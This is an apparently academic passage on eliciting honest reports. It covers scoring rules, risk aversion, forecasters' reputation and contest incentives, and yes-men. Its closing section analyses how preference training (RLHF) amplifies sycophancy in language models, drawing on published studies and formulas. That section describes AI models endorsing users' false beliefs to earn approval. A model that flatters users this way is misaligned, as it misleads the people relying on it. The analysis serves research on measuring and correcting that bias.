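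The incentive to hedge was weak in that game, so the researchers designed a second one that made the hedge obvious. Two players each chose X or Y and earned money only if their choices differed. Each also guessed the other's choice and said how sure he was. A player who chose X and guessed with full confidence that his partner would also choose X was certain of 15 or 16 points. When both tasks paid, 13 of 40 people gave such hedged answers, compared with 12 of 74 when only one task paid. That difference is at the edge of statistical significance. The difference was clearer in the questionnaires, where 15 of the 40 explained the hedge, compared with 2 of the 74. Some of those who explained it chose Y instead of hedging because they expected others to hedge by choosing X, which suggests that an opportunity to hedge can change what people believe as well as what they report.

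### Repairs based on a known attitude to risk

If the employer knows the engineer's utility function, she can choose payments whose *utilities* form a proper score. Liu and Saona credit this observation to Fang and colleagues (2010). The employer starts with the quadratic score q = 1 − (r − x)² and applies the inverse of the utility function. For exponential utility, with payments still between 0 and 1, this gives

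payment = −(1/θ) log(1 − (1 − e^(−θ))q).

At θ = 2, a report of 0.72 now pays 0.80 if the bearing is worn and 0.27 if it is sound, while a report of 0.50 pays 0.52 either way. The honest report is riskier than under the plain quadratic score, where it pays 0.92 or 0.48. But the safe report also pays less, 0.52 instead of 0.75, and the engineer values the honest gamble more, at 0.59.

Liu and Saona characterize all the scoring rules that are proper for an agent with a known θ. Their result parallels Savage's picture of proper rules as tangents to a convex curve, but uses e^(−θs) in place of each payment s. This transformed payment is smaller when the payment is larger. A rule is proper for this agent exactly when the transformed payments for each report are the heights at 0 and 1 of a line that touches a positive concave curve at that report. The agent wants the lowest expected transformed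 payment, which is the line's height at his belief. Every such line lies on or above the curve, so he can do no better than choose the one that touches it at his belief.

The repair can itself distort reports if the employer misjudges θ. A risk-neutral engineer who faces the payments designed for θ = 2 would exaggerate, reporting 0.94 when her belief is 0.72.

*A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) corrects the reports instead of changing the payments. Each person first reports on events with known probabilities, which reveals how their reports depart from the truth. The researchers then use this relation in reverse to infer the person's beliefs about other events. The distortion need not come from risk aversion, but it must be the same in both tasks. Armantier and Treich's results cast doubt on that condition. In their fitted curves for ordinary pay,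 a report of 0.62 corresponds to a true probability of 0.66 for the simplest dice events but 0.72 for sums of dice. It is also unclear how to extend the correction to people with outside stakes, particularly when the researcher doesn't know the stakes.

Many experimenters try to reduce this bias by paying small amounts. This works under exponential utility because it lowers θ, but it also weakens the incentive to think carefully. If relative risk aversion falls with income, smaller payments can increase the bias.

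### Repairs meant to work for everyone

Ideally, a rule would be proper whatever the agent's attitude to risk. Liu and Saona show that few rules can achieve this if each combination of report and outcome leads to a fixed payment. Leaving aside reports of exactly 0 or 1, if a rule is proper for every θ above zero, either its payments don't depend on the report, or it pays one amount if the outcome named as more likely occurs and a smaller amount if it doesn't.

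The proof considers an agent so risk-averse that only the worse of the two payments matters to him. He will report honestly at every belief only if the worse payment is the same for all reports. If two reports give that payment for the same outcome, they must also give the same payment for the other outcome, because otherwise everyone would choose the one that pays more. This leaves at most two pairs of payments. An employer who wants one rule that works for every degree of risk aversion can therefore learn that the engineer thinks the bearing is more likely worn than sound, but not whether he puts the probability at 0.51 or 0.99.

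An employer may also accept a coarse answer in order to encourage research. Liu and Saona also ask which rule gives an agent with a known θ the strongest incentive to do costly research when payments must stay between fixed limits. They find that an optimal rule needs only two pairs of payments, one for reports above the prior and one for reports below it. The agent has good reason to investigate, but his report affects his payment only through whether it is above or below the prior.

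Rewarding reports with chances of winning a prize, rather than with money, avoids the restriction to coarse answers. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), Hossain and Okui use the score to set the probability of winning a fixed prize. With the quadratic score, an engineer who says 0.72 has a 92% chance of winning if the bearing is worn and a 48% chance if it is sound. Since he believes the probability of wear is 0.72, his overall chance is 79.8%, compared with 75% if he says 0.50. The only possible outcomes are winning the prize and not winning it, so an expected-utility maximizer, however risk-averse, does best by reporting honestly, which gives him the highest overall chance of winning.

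This argument assumes that the prize is worth the same to him whether or not the bearing is worn. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, stresses that lottery payments still require this assumption. If the engineer with θ = 2 also receives a bonus of half the prize when the bearing is worn, the prize adds less to his utility in that case. His reported log-odds fall by θΔ, or 1, and he reports 0.49 instead of 0.72. As Armantier and Treich note, lottery payments would still work if the bonus and any side bets were also paid as chances to win the prize, but a researcher rarely controls a person's outside income.

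Tsakas proposes a way to detect the direction of such a distortion, though not its size, with one extra question. Suppose a Democrat has reported the probability that her party's candidate will win. The researcher then offers her a choice between two coin tosses. In the first, either she wins the prize and the researcher donates to the candidate's campaign, or neither happens. In the second, either she wins the prize or the researcher donates, but not both. The donation makes the candidate's victory a little more likely, so she prefers the first toss if she values the prize more after a victory. Valuing the prize this way would also have led her to report too high a probability. If she chooses the second toss, her report was too low, and if she is indifferent, it was honest.

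Even without an outside stake, lottery payments may not produce honest reports. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that people paid under the binarized rule still gave reports too close to the centre. Telling participants more about the incentives made the deviations worse. When the researchers had people choose directly among the rule's lotteries, most didn't choose the one that maximizes expected utility.

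Concave utility for money can't explain these results, because under the binarized rule it gives an expected-utility maximizer no reason to hedge. People may instead treat chances of winning as if they were money. If the engineer reports 0.62 instead of 0.72, his chance of winning if the bearing is sound rises from 48% to 62%, while his overall chance falls by only one percentage point. Someone who looks at the two cases separately may find that attractive. Blanco and colleagues found similar behavior among people paid for only one of two tasks. A few deliberately gave answers that guaranteed a 50% chance of some payment, because they preferred known odds to relying on their guess about the other player.

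The same habit may affect reports when people are paid in cash. If so, an experimenter who assumes that concave utility causes all the movement toward one half will overestimate θ, and payments designed for that θ will encourage people to exaggerate.

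## Reputation, contests and pleasing a superior

A scoring rule sets in advance what each report will earn. Most advisers and professional forecasters face less predictable rewards, because their pay or influence depends on the opinion that an employer, a client or an audience forms of them from what they say. The engineer therefore has to consider how his report will look as well as how accurate it is. Even if he is indifferent to risk, this can move his report toward the common view, toward his superior's view, or away from both.

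### Looking well informed

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, studied two such situations with normal distributions, like those in the earlier example of the bearing's temperature. Suppose everyone shares the engineer's prior, with its mean of m = 60°C, and his good gauge (τ = 3°C) reads u = 80°C. As before, the honest forecast gives the reading a weight w of 0.8:

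b = m + w(u − m) = 76°C.

In the first model, the engineer wants his employer to think he is talented, meaning he tends to get accurate readings. Neither knows in advance how talented he is. She hears his forecast, later learns the true temperature, and works out what reading he must have had. The closer that reading is to the truth, the better she thinks of him.

Suppose she takes his forecasts to be honest. If he reports 76, she infers a reading of 80. But he expects the true temperature to be about 76, so he expects his reading to look four degrees too high. He would rather she thought he had seen 76. An honest engineer who had seen 76 would have reported 60 + 0.8 × 16, or 72.8, so he reports 72.8. In general, he reports

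r = m + w(b − m) = m + w²(u − m).

He would give the same report under a quadratic extremity penalty anchored at the prior, with weight λ = (1 − w)/w. The weight is 0.25 for the good gauge (w = 0.8) and 4 for the poor one (w = 0.2). With the poor gauge, he reports 60.8 instead of an honest 64.

The trick works only if the employer doesn't expect it. If she does, she works back from 72.8 to the true reading of 80, and he gains nothing. To make her infer 76, he would then have to report 70.2, or 68.2 if she expected that too. Each round multiplies the forecast's distance from the prior by 0.8, so the forecast settles only at the prior of 60, where it conveys nothing. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no reporting rule can last if it lets the employer recover his exact reading, because he would always prefer her to infer a different one.

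In one equilibrium, the engineer's wish to look like a good forecaster leads him to say only whether his reading was above or below 60. When the employer hears "above", she estimates 64.3, whether the gauge showed 61 or 80. She is right on average, so the forecast is no longer shaded, but her mean squared error is 17.7, compared with 7.2 if she had his honest figure.

Some shading can persist if the employer is naive, or if the engineer cares about accuracy as well as reputation. If the employer commits in advance to judging him only by how far his forecast is from the truth, his best strategy is to report honestly. If he knows his own ability, he may instead have an incentive to exaggerate. Well-informed people's honest forecasts stray further from the prior than other people's, so a bold forecast can signal talent.

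### Winning a contest

In the second model, many forecasters compete for a prize for coming closest to the truth. Each has a private reading of the same quality. A forecaster's expected prize is his chance of being right divided by the number of rivals who would be right with him. Because everyone starts from the same prior, forecasts cluster around 60°C, so a forecaster who correctly predicts an unusual temperature shares the prize with fewer people.

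An engineer who starts from his honest forecast of 76 gains by moving outward. His belief peaks at 76, so a small step barely reduces his chance of being right, while the number of rivals falls at a steady rate. To find where he stops, suppose that his rivals give their readings a weight of C. If the true temperature is r, their forecasts centre on m + C(r − m), with a standard deviation of Cτ. Taking logarithms and dropping constants, he maximizes

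−(r − b)²/(2wτ²) + (1 − C)²(r − m)²/(2C²τ²).

The first term comes from his own belief about the temperature, which has variance wτ². The second comes from the thinning of the competition, and it acts like an extremity penalty with a negative weight. Setting the derivative to zero gives (r − b)/w = (1 − C)²(r − m)/C². In equilibrium he uses the same weight as everyone else, so r − m = C(u − m), and the condition simplifies to

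(1 − w)C² = w(1 − C).

The solution always lies between w and 1, so every forecaster exaggerates, but none simply repeats his raw reading. The table shows the forecasts that follow a reading of 80°C.

| Situation | Good gauge (w = 0.8) | Poor gauge (w = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast | 76.0 | 64.0 |
| Reputation, with an employer who expects honesty | 72.8 | 60.8 |
| Reputation, with an employer who expects strategy | "above 60", understood as 64.3 | "above 60", understood as 62.1 |
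| Contest | 76.6 | 67.8 |

If his rivals were all honest, the engineer would exaggerate more, because their forecasts would be closer to the prior. With the poor gauge he would then have no best forecast, since a more extreme one would always look better. The rivals' own exaggeration limits his. Unlike the vague reports in the reputation model, contest forecasts preserve the forecasters' information, and a reader who knows the rule can work out each reading from the forecast.

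As the gauges become uninformative, the contest forecasts spread out until their distribution matches the prior, instead of converging on 60. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, had already found this pattern among forecasters who all have the same information. In their model, some clients follow forecasts closely and value accuracy, while occasional users go to whoever did best last time. An employer therefore pays a forecaster for accuracy and for the publicity that comes from being right, which the forecaster shares with everyone who made the same forecast.

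Suppose that only publicity matters, and that 40 forecasters agree that growth will be 1%, 2% or 3%, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If all 40 forecast 2%, anyone who switches to 3% has a one in four chance of getting all the publicity instead of a one in two chance of getting a fortieth of it. Forecasters keep switching until 10 forecast 1%, 20 forecast 2% and 10 forecast 3%, when nobody can gain by switching. Their forecasts then differ even though their beliefs are identical. When accuracy matters too, the number who choose each value is proportional to its probability divided by k + ρd², where d is the value's distance from the mean, ρ is the importance of accuracy relative to publicity, and k is the constant that makes the numbers add up. A larger ρ moves forecasts toward the centre.

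Laster and colleagues tested this with 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth by 129 firms in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. They expected independent forecasting firms, which need publicity, to stray furthest from the average forecast, and industrial corporations, which use forecasts for planning, to stay closest. Independent firms' forecasts differed from the average by 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for industrial corporations. Firm type explained 10% of the variation in the size of these differences but less than 1% when direction was also counted, so there was little sign that firms forecast whatever would suit their industry.

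The average forecast beat 37 of the 38 firms with long enough records, and its typical error was 22% smaller than the average firm's, so a forecaster who cared only about accuracy would have done well to stay near it. But the data don't show what the forecasters believed. Independent firms may have used more unusual methods, or felt more confident in them. The researchers call the evidence for strategic behaviour indirect.

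### Herding and exaggeration in practice

Honest forecasts can look like herding, because they average only 76°C when the bearing is at 80°C. Ottaviani and Sørensen recommend comparing each forecast with its error. If a forecast is honest, its value doesn't help predict whether it is too high or too low. Among forecasts above 60°C, those shaded toward 60°C will be too low on average, and exaggerated ones will be too high.

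Most of the studies reviewed found exaggeration, including some on stock analysts that controlled for information already public. Some economists question how firm these results are, because a single unexpected event can push every forecaster's error in the same direction, leaving fewer independent observations than there appear to be. Forecasters may also exaggerate for reasons other than contests, either to signal an ability they know they have or because they sincerely overrate their own information. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* supports a broader explanation, since it finds that people who don't forecast professionally also revise their forecasts too much.

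Trueman (1994), in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, modelled stock analysts whose pay depends on how able their clients think they are. He showed that they tend to forecast company earnings closer to the prior expectation than their information justifies, and that the less able ones tend to repeat forecasts other analysts have already announced. A weak analyst knows that an unusual forecast of his own is probably wrong, and that clients will hold the mistake against him when the company reports its earnings. If he repeats an earlier forecast, clients can't easily tell him from an able analyst who reached the same figure independently.

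Data on which analysts herd fit this account. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had a record of accuracy, had more experience or worked for a larger brokerage. But honest analysts would produce some of the same pattern, because those with better information should give it more weight, and their forecasts would then differ more from the consensus.

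Emory Business' *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011) describes a study by Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Woojin Kim of stock recommendations for 5,714 firms from 1993 to 2005. They argue that herding usually does little damage because investors know about it. Investors can correct for a predictable bias, but they can't recover information that the analysts never revealed. A researcher who mistook shaded forecasts for honest ones would see a rational market respond strongly to small changes in them and wrongly conclude that it was overreacting.

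### Yes-men

In both of Ottaviani and Sørensen's models, everyone eventually learns the truth. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, instead considered a superior who has to judge a subordinate by her own opinion. As *Why Yes Men* describes the set-up, a boss needs to estimate some quantity, and an employee can measure it more accurately by working harder. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever know more than these two figures, she can reward his effort only by paying him more when his figure is close to hers.

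Suppose a manager uses this scheme to pay the engineer for estimating the bearing's temperature. Careful work raises his expected pay, because a more accurate estimate of the temperature is also a better prediction of her reading. If he knows nothing about her opinion, he also does best by reporting honestly. Her gauge's errors average zero, so his best guess of her reading is the same as his best guess of the temperature, 76°C.

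The problem arises when he gets a hint of what she thinks. Suppose her gauge's errors have a standard deviation of 6°C, and a remark of hers suggests that it showed 66°C. His errors in interpreting her have a standard deviation of about 5.4°C. The hint bears on two different questions.

After his own reading, the variance of his belief about the temperature is 7.2. Her gauge adds 36 and his uncertainty about her hint adds 28.8, for a total of 72. To estimate the temperature, he should give the hint a weight of 7.2/72, or 0.1, which lowers his honest belief from 76 to 75. The correct weight for predicting *her reading* is (7.2 + 36)/72, or 0.6, which lowers his best guess from 76 to 70. She pays him for matching her reading, so he reports 70. Although he has treated the evidence correctly throughout, the five-degree gap between his honest belief and his report is sycophancy.

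The manager can't fully correct for this, even if she knows exactly how he shades his reports. She knows her own reading but not what he took her remark to mean, so his mistakes about her opinion add error to his report. Even after her best correction, his report is no more useful to her than a reading from a gauge whose errors have a standard deviation of 10.5°C, although the errors of the gauge he used have a standard deviation of only 3°C. An honest report of 75 would have been almost as useful as his gauge's reading.

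The firm can restore honesty by dropping incentive pay, and Prendergast shows that this is sometimes its best choice. On a fixed salary, the engineer has no reason to flatter the manager, but he also has no financial reason to measure carefully. In this example, the manager would gain from paying a fixed salary if the engineer then gave her his plain reading and its errors had a standard deviation below 10.5. Prendergast also predicts that the urge to conform will lead firms to centralize more decisions. The losses arise even when workers are indifferent to risk, so they don't depend on hedging caused by risk aversion.

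The wish to impress a superior can also lead to defiance instead of conformity. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, point out that a subordinate may have honest reasons to follow an instruction that conflicts with his own evidence, because the instruction also contains information. But if only he knows how good his evidence is, he may defy the instruction to suggest that his evidence is strong. The same reversal occurs in Ottaviani and Sørensen's reputation model when forecasters know their own ability.

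### Avoiding statements that look biased

An adviser may also worry about seeming biased rather than incompetent. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) gives the example of a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker she advises will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other matters. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is mistaken, even if all she wants is for him to make good decisions in the future.

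In Morris's model, the truth is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and an adviser receives a signal that is usually right. A good adviser wants the decision maker to act on the truth, while a biased one always wants him to act as if the truth were 1. After he acts, he learns the truth, updates his opinion of the adviser, and consults her once more on a new question. Her reputation no longer matters then, so a good adviser reports her signal and a biased one says 1.

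Suppose the signal is right 80% of the time and the decision maker thinks there is a 75% chance that the adviser is good. If she says 1 on the last occasion, he raises his probability that 1 is correct from 0.50 to 0.68. If he were 90% sure that she was good, he would raise it to 0.75. A good reputation is valuable to an honest adviser because it makes her later advice more effective.

Now suppose that both types behave this way on the first occasion too. If the adviser says 1 and turns out to be right, the probability that she is good still falls, from 0.75 to 0.71, because a biased adviser would have said 1 whatever her signal. If she turns out to be wrong, it falls to 0.38. If she says 0, the decision maker concludes that she is certainly good. A good adviser whose signal is 1 can therefore protect her reputation only by saying 0.

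If honest advisers do this more often, the statement 1 becomes a stronger sign of bias, and the decision maker learns less about the question from the statement 0. Morris proves that if an honest adviser cares enough about her reputation, the first round of advice conveys no information. Biased advisers also stop saying 1, since they would lose their reputation without persuading anyone. Nobody can then tell the two types apart, even though the honest adviser was trying to distinguish herself from the biased one.

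Advisers' concern for their reputations harms the decision maker when it deprives him of information. If advisers merely chose different words and everyone understood them, there would be no harm. Their concern can also benefit him, because it restrains biased advisers and may help him identify them. In Morris's model, these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm from silencing honest advisers.

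This kind of pressure moves the adviser away from whatever a biased person would say, so it doesn't necessarily moderate her report. If biased advisers are known for calling every question balanced, an honest one has a reason to overstate her confidence.

### Confirming what the audience believes

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) studies news outlets whose customers are unsure of the outlets' quality. A customer who reasons correctly will think better of an outlet that reports what he already considers likely. Outlets that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports toward their customers' prior beliefs, which can leave everyone worse off.

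Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a claim is true. He also thinks an outlet is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or worthless (no better than a coin toss). An excellent outlet would report "true" with probability 0.8 and a worthless one with probability 0.5, so he puts the chance that the outlet is excellent at 62% after a report of "true" and 29% after a report of "false". An excellent outlet that has discovered the claim to be false would therefore damage its reputation with him by reporting it.

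That changes if the reader later learns the truth. A correct report then raises his estimate of the probability that the outlet is excellent to 67%, and an incorrect one lowers it to zero. If the outlet cares about the expected value of this estimate and the reader takes reports at face value, the outlet does better to report the unwelcome discovery whenever he has more than about a one-in-three chance of learning the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise predict less bias where customers receive independent evidence, and they find that competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce bias. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* names customers' prior beliefs, later feedback and competition as the main influences on the direction and strength of slant.

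### What decides the direction

Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, treat reputation, contests and bias in a single framework, which is useful because one forecaster may face all three. Whether these incentives make a report more moderate or more extreme depends on who judges it, what the judge compares it with, and whether the truth becomes known.

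| Who judges | What the judge looks at | Truth observed later? | Effect on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer who has committed to a rule | Size of the error | Yes | None |
| Employer who expects honesty | Reading inferred from the forecast | Yes | Toward the shared prior |
| Employer who expects strategy | Same | Yes | Vaguer, but unbiased |
| Contest organizer | Rank among rivals | Yes | Away from the shared prior |
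| Superior with her own estimate | Distance from that estimate | No | Toward what the subordinate thinks she believes |
| Decision maker who suspects bias | Whether a biased adviser would say it | Yes | Away from the biased adviser's position |
| Audience unsure of the source's quality | Fit with its own prior | No, or rarely | Toward the audience's prior |

People may still report dishonestly even if their audience will later learn the truth. An excellent news outlet can risk an unwelcome report because it can expect the facts to prove it right. But Morris's adviser still has a reason to misreport, because she loses standing even when she is right, and so does the forecaster whose employer uses the truth to judge the information behind his forecast.

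A superior's opinion often coincides with the audience's prior, and then a report that moves toward one also moves toward the other. But when the superior holds an unusual view, trying to please her can make a report more extreme, while concern for a wider reputation makes it more cautious. Suppose the engineer's gauge again reads 80°C, but the manager's remark suggests that she saw 90. The hint raises his honest belief to 77.4. If she pays him for matching her reading, he reports 84.4, which is further from the shared prior of 60 than either his belief or his gauge. If he instead moved his report toward the prior to protect his wider reputation, he would report less than 77.4.

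## Training on approval

Training a language model on people's ratings can give it an incentive to agree with users if the raters prefer replies that do so, much as a manager who pays for agreement gets yes-men. This can happen without the model intending to please anyone, because the training makes well-rated replies more probable. A short formula shows how much more probable they become.

### From comparisons to a reward

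Preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. First, people compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Second, developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, which gives any reply a numerical score. Third, they train the language model to produce replies with high scores and penalize it for moving away from a *reference model*, which is usually the language model as it was before this step.

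The second step often uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of people preferring one reply to another equal the difference between the two rewards. If 60% of raters prefer the first reply, its reward is higher by log(60/40), or 0.41.

Sharma and colleagues based their finding that people tend to prefer replies matching the user's views on 15,000 pairs of replies, which GPT-4 compared on 23 features. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose, but truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The raters' preference for agreement therefore seems modest, though the third step can increase it considerably.

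### The exponential tilt

Suppose a language model takes the engineer's place and must either endorse or reject the technician's claim that the bearing is worn. The reference model endorses it with probability q and the trained model with probability p. Endorsing earns R more than rejecting, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Training maximizes

pR − β KL(p‖q).

As with the geometric mixture, the derivative of the KL term is a difference in log-odds, so setting the whole derivative to zero gives

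log-odds(p) = log-odds(q) + R/β.

The reward adds R/β to the log-odds of the endorsed answer. If q = 0.30 and R/β = 1, the odds of 3 to 7 increase by a factor of 2.72, and p is 0.54. The KL penalty keeps the model from endorsing every time. Always endorsing would give a reward of β and a penalty of 1.20β, for a net loss of 0.20β, whereas endorsing 54% of the time gives a net gain of 0.42β.

| Reference probability of endorsing | After a tilt of R/β = 1 | After a tilt of R/β = 3 |
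|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.169 |
| 0.30 | 0.538 | 0.896 |
| 0.72 | 0.875 | 0.981 |
| 0.95 | 0.981 | 0.997 |

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same result for any number of possible replies. The probabilities must sum to one, so Fan adds a Lagrange multiplier for that constraint and sets the derivative for each reply to zero. The trained probability of each reply is its reference probability times e^(reward/β), divided by a constant that makes the total one. This reweighting is called an *exponential tilt*. Fan notes that practical training methods only approximate it.

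Under the Bradley–Terry model, the formula also implies that training can amplify a slight preference. To get the trained odds, raise the raters' odds of preferring the endorsement to the power 1/β and multiply by the reference odds. Suppose raters prefer endorsements by 56 to 44, or odds of 1.27. A reference probability of 0.30 rises only to 0.35 with β = 1, but it rises to 0.83 with β = 0.1, because the multiplier is then 1.27 to the tenth power, or about 11.

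### Why a reward is not evidence

The tilt looks like Bayes' rule, which also adds a constant to the log-odds. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference model as a prior over texts, e^(reward/β) as the evidence, and the ideal trained model as the posterior. The evidence is the assumption that the model's output is optimal under the reward. They show that maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the trained model to this posterior, a standard way of approximating Bayesian inference.

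The Bayesian view explains why the penalty is needed. Without it, the best policy would produce only the highest-reward text, even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. Researchers had seen models lose fluency and variety this way in translation, summarization and dialogue. The Bayesian view also separates two kinds of failure, choosing the wrong target and approximating the target badly. Sycophancy caused by a reward for agreement is the first kind, so a better optimizer would only reproduce it more faithfully.

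But the evidence in this account is about which reply earns a high reward, not about the bearing. In Case A, the vibration reading multiplies the odds of wear by 6 because a worn bearing is more likely to produce it. A reward with R/β = 1.79 would have the same effect on the answer, even if the technician claimed wear at every pump, which would make her claim uninformative. If the developers then halved β, the factor would rise from 6 to 36, although nobody had learned anything new about the pump. Fan's term "pseudo-likelihood" is therefore a better name for e^(reward/β).

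A reward for endorsement can add to the effect of real evidence. If the reference model endorses the claim with the honest probability of 0.72, a tilt of R/β = 1 raises that probability to 0.875, and a tilt of 3 raises it to 0.98, above the technician's own 0.95. The reward can push the probability past her figure because, unlike the agreement weight μ, it does not depend on closeness to that figure.

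Some shift toward users' views can still be legitimate. If raters checked the facts, the reward would favour true replies, and the model might learn how far users' claims usually deserve trust. The sycophantic part of the shift comes from any extra approval raters give for agreement itself.

### When training increases agreement

In the example so far, every endorsement earned the same reward. Real replies that agree with a user differ in quality, as do replies that correct him. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases agreement in this more general case. They consider prompts that state or imply a false belief, and measure sycophancy as the average probability that the model agrees with it. (Their β measures the strength of optimization and equals 1/β in the notation used here.)

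Let A be 1 if a reply agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects him, and let W be the reply's weight, e^(reward/β). For any one prompt, their first theorem says that the change in the probability of agreement is

Cov(A, W) / E[W],

where the covariance and the mean are over the reference model's replies. Training therefore makes agreement more common exactly when agreeing replies tend to have larger weights. Since A is either 0 or 1, the change is also equal to

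q(1 − q)(W₁ − W₀) / (qW₁ + (1 − q)W₀),

where W₁ is the average weight of the agreeing replies and W₀ that of the correcting ones. In the earlier example W₁ is 2.72 and W₀ is 1, and the formula gives 0.238, the rise from 0.30 to 0.538. The factor q(1 − q) is close to zero when the reference model almost always gives the same answer, so a moderate reward gap has little effect on a model that is already sure.

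When optimization is weak (β is large), W is close to 1 + reward/β, and the change is approximately q(1 − q)/β times the difference between the two groups' average rewards. Its direction then depends only on whether agreeing replies have the higher average reward.

Strong optimization depends more on the best replies in each group, so it can move the agreement rate in the opposite direction from weak optimization. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which every agreeing reply gets a reward of 1, a few correcting replies get much more, and the rest get 0. Suppose one correcting reply in ten gets 3. Correcting replies then average only 0.3, and light training (β = 2) raises the agreement rate from 0.30 to 0.34. Under heavier training (β = 0.5), the few excellent corrections outweigh the agreeing replies, and the rate falls to 0.07. The reverse can happen if a few flattering replies are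 unusually well written. A developer who checks only average rewards, or only a lightly trained model, may therefore draw the wrong conclusion about heavier training.

Developers can also use a reward model without retraining, by sampling N replies and keeping the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar covariance result for this *best-of-N* method, with a power of the reply's rank in place of W. If the model agrees 30% of the time and agreeing replies always outscore corrections, the method returns an agreeing reply whenever at least one of the N replies agrees, which happens 51% of the time when N is 2 and 76% when N is 4.

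### Where the reward gap comes from

The raters are the obvious source. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias as the log-odds that they prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices correctly and there are enough comparisons, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing replies minus that of the correcting ones. Under weak optimization, raters biased toward agreement on a prompt will therefore make the model more sycophantic on that prompt.

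The bias is an average of log-odds, so it can be negative even when agreeing replies win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the rest win only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so weak optimization makes agreement rarer.

If people's choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, a positive bias does not guarantee a positive reward gap, but a further theorem shows that a large enough bias does. If all the relevant probabilities, actual and fitted, lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and the reward model's estimates are off by 0.02 on average, an average log-odds above 0.22 is enough, which corresponds to raters preferring agreement about 55.5% of the time.

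This bias favours whatever the user has said, so it can appear on both sides of a debate, and including equal numbers of users from each side doesn't remove it. Raters may find agreement kinder, or they may share the user's mistake and prefer the reply that confirms their own belief. If shared mistakes are an important cause, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

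Using independent raters does not fully solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues wrote replies to 266 misconceptions and showed them to crowd-workers, who were not the users with the misconceptions and could not look anything up. The workers usually preferred a helpful correction to a persuasive endorsement of the misconception, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

### How often reward models favour agreement

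Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in practice, using factual questions with a user's doubt or suggested answer added. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across the three models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

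They then used another language model to test whether the gap predicts behaviour. As N grew, best-of-N selection chose replies that agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The direction of these results supports the theory, but the 30–40% figure is a less reliable guide to the size of the problem. The researchers obtained agreeing replies by instructing a model to support the user and never correct him, and corrections by telling it to put accuracy first. These instructions may also have changed the tone, and reward models may score an encouraging or assertive style higher whatever the content. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment. At least one prompt, about the model's favourite colour, had no false belief to correct.

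Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an assistant released in 2023, and found that its scores depended heavily on how a correction was written. A persuasive endorsement of a misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, the correction usually scored higher, although for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still did so 45% of the time. The endorsements had an advantage, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

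Best-of-N selection with this reward model reduced two forms of sycophancy: changing answers to suit the user and repeating the user's mistakes. During reinforcement learning with the same reward model, repeated mistakes and slanted feedback became more common. Approval training can therefore increase one kind of sycophancy while reducing another, as one would expect if agreement is only one of several things raters reward.

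### A penalty for agreement

If the reward favours agreement by a known amount, developers can subtract that amount. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy that is closest in KL divergence to the fully trained one but agrees with false beliefs no more often than the reference model did. They prove that there is exactly one, and that ordinary training finds it if each agreeing reply to a false belief loses

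c = β log(W₁/W₀),

or nothing when W₁ is no larger than W₀. If every agreeing reply earned R more than every correction, c is simply R. The penalty brings the agreement rate back to the reference model's 0.30, while leaving the relative probabilities of the replies within each group as training had set them. A model would therefore still learn to prefer a clear correction to a muddled one.

A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which stops agreement from rising on average. Both versions require developers to recognize agreement, which is difficult when a reply endorses a claim only by what it leaves out. Developers must also know which beliefs are false, because penalizing all agreement could suppress endorsements that the evidence supports. Shapira and colleagues did not train a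 model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a cruder penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection.

### What the KL penalty preserves

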